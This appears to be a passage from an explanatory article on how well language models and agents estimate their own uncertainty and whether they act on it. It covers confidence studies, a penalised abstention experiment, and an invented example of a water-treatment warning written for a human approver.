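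### A language model's stated confidence

The easiest way to get a warning from a language model is to ask how confident it is. Another way is to ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. But repeated answers come from a single set of weights, so they have even more in common than answers from different members of an ensemble. If a model is wrong about how failover works, it can make the same mistake 20 times. The variation also depends on a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

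Sehwag and colleagues also tested stated confidence on the *SciPredict* questions. Models and human experts rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever ratings they gave. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated infeasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. (They were right about 20% of the time overall, so at most a quarter of their answers can have been in the top group.)

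The models' accuracy also rose with the experts' feasibility ratings. So some questions were easier for the models, but their own ratings didn't identify which. For these models, an expert's opinion on whether a result is predictable would have been a better warning than the model's confidence.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It uses a language model to predict what an agent's actions will do in text-based environments, and in most settings the model's more confident predictions were more often exactly right. The method retrieves similar past actions from a memory, so many of its predictions have close precedents, while the questions in *SciPredict* are about new experiments. That difference might explain the conflicting results, but the models and tasks differ too.

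### Correct warnings that the planner ignores

Even a good estimate of uncertainty is useless if it doesn't affect the decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining scored 0. It is therefore worth answering only if the probability c of being right satisfies

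$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined, even at the highest penalties. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the rule to the models' stated confidence and recalculated the scores. These are some of the results on a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and divided by 1 + λ:

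| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score from applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

GPT-5-nano's main problem was answering despite low confidence. Making it decline when its confidence was low would have prevented nearly all its losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have lost heavily under the same rule, because it was often very confident and wrong, so a developer would need to do more than connect its confidence to its decisions. All ten models in the full comparison improved under the rule, but every one still scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

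*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found signs of a similar gap in simple grid worlds. Some failures seemed to come from how agents turned information into actions, but the paper's measurements can't identify the cause of each failure.

Acting on a warning can be simple. In one maze, Wen and colleagues ran the same agent twice, once with a rule that made it turn back when its uncertainty stayed high for three frames. It reached the goal in 190 steps with the rule and 362 without it. This was a single demonstration, but across two altered maps, the rule took effect 145 times, 143 of them inside a room that had changed. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* lists other possible responses to low confidence, including planning fewer steps ahead, using a fallback policy, stopping safely and asking for data.

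### An illustration of a useful warning

It is often sensible to ask a person, who then needs more than a confidence score. In an invented example, an AI agent proposes that a city disinfect its water with chloramine instead of chlorine, to reduce unwanted by-products. The city has 6,000 homes with lead pipes and has never used chloramine. The agent forecasts that lead will exceed the legal limit in 2% of those homes, the same share as now.

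| Part of the warning | What the person approving the plan would read |
|---|---|
| Nearest recorded action | In 2023 the city cut its chlorine dose by 40% for eight weeks. The share of tested homes above the lead limit stayed at 2%. |
| Feature that differs | The city still used chlorine in 2023. It has no records of lead levels with chloramine. |
| Assumption behind the forecast | The mineral layer inside old lead pipes will stay as stable with chloramine as it is with chlorine. |
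| Range without the assumption | Anywhere from 0 to 100% of the 6,000 homes could exceed the limit. |
| Smallest test | Dig up 40 old lead pipes. For six months, run water with chloramine through 20 of them and water with chlorine through the others, and measure the lead. |

If the 20 pipes are a fair sample and none releases too much lead, the city can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of its lead pipes would do so over six months. To lower that limit to 2%, the city would need to test about 150 pipes and find no failures. But 20 are enough to detect the worst case, in which the layer breaks down in most pipes, before anyone drinks the water.

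The person approving the plan can act on each row, because a water chemist may know that the assumption is doubtful and another city may have the missing records. A high standard deviation or a disagreement between networks could at best show that chloramine is new to the data. Recognizing that the mineral layer is what matters requires knowing how pipes corrode. A language model may have learned this from its training text, but someone still has to check whether the forecast depends on other assumptions that the model left out.
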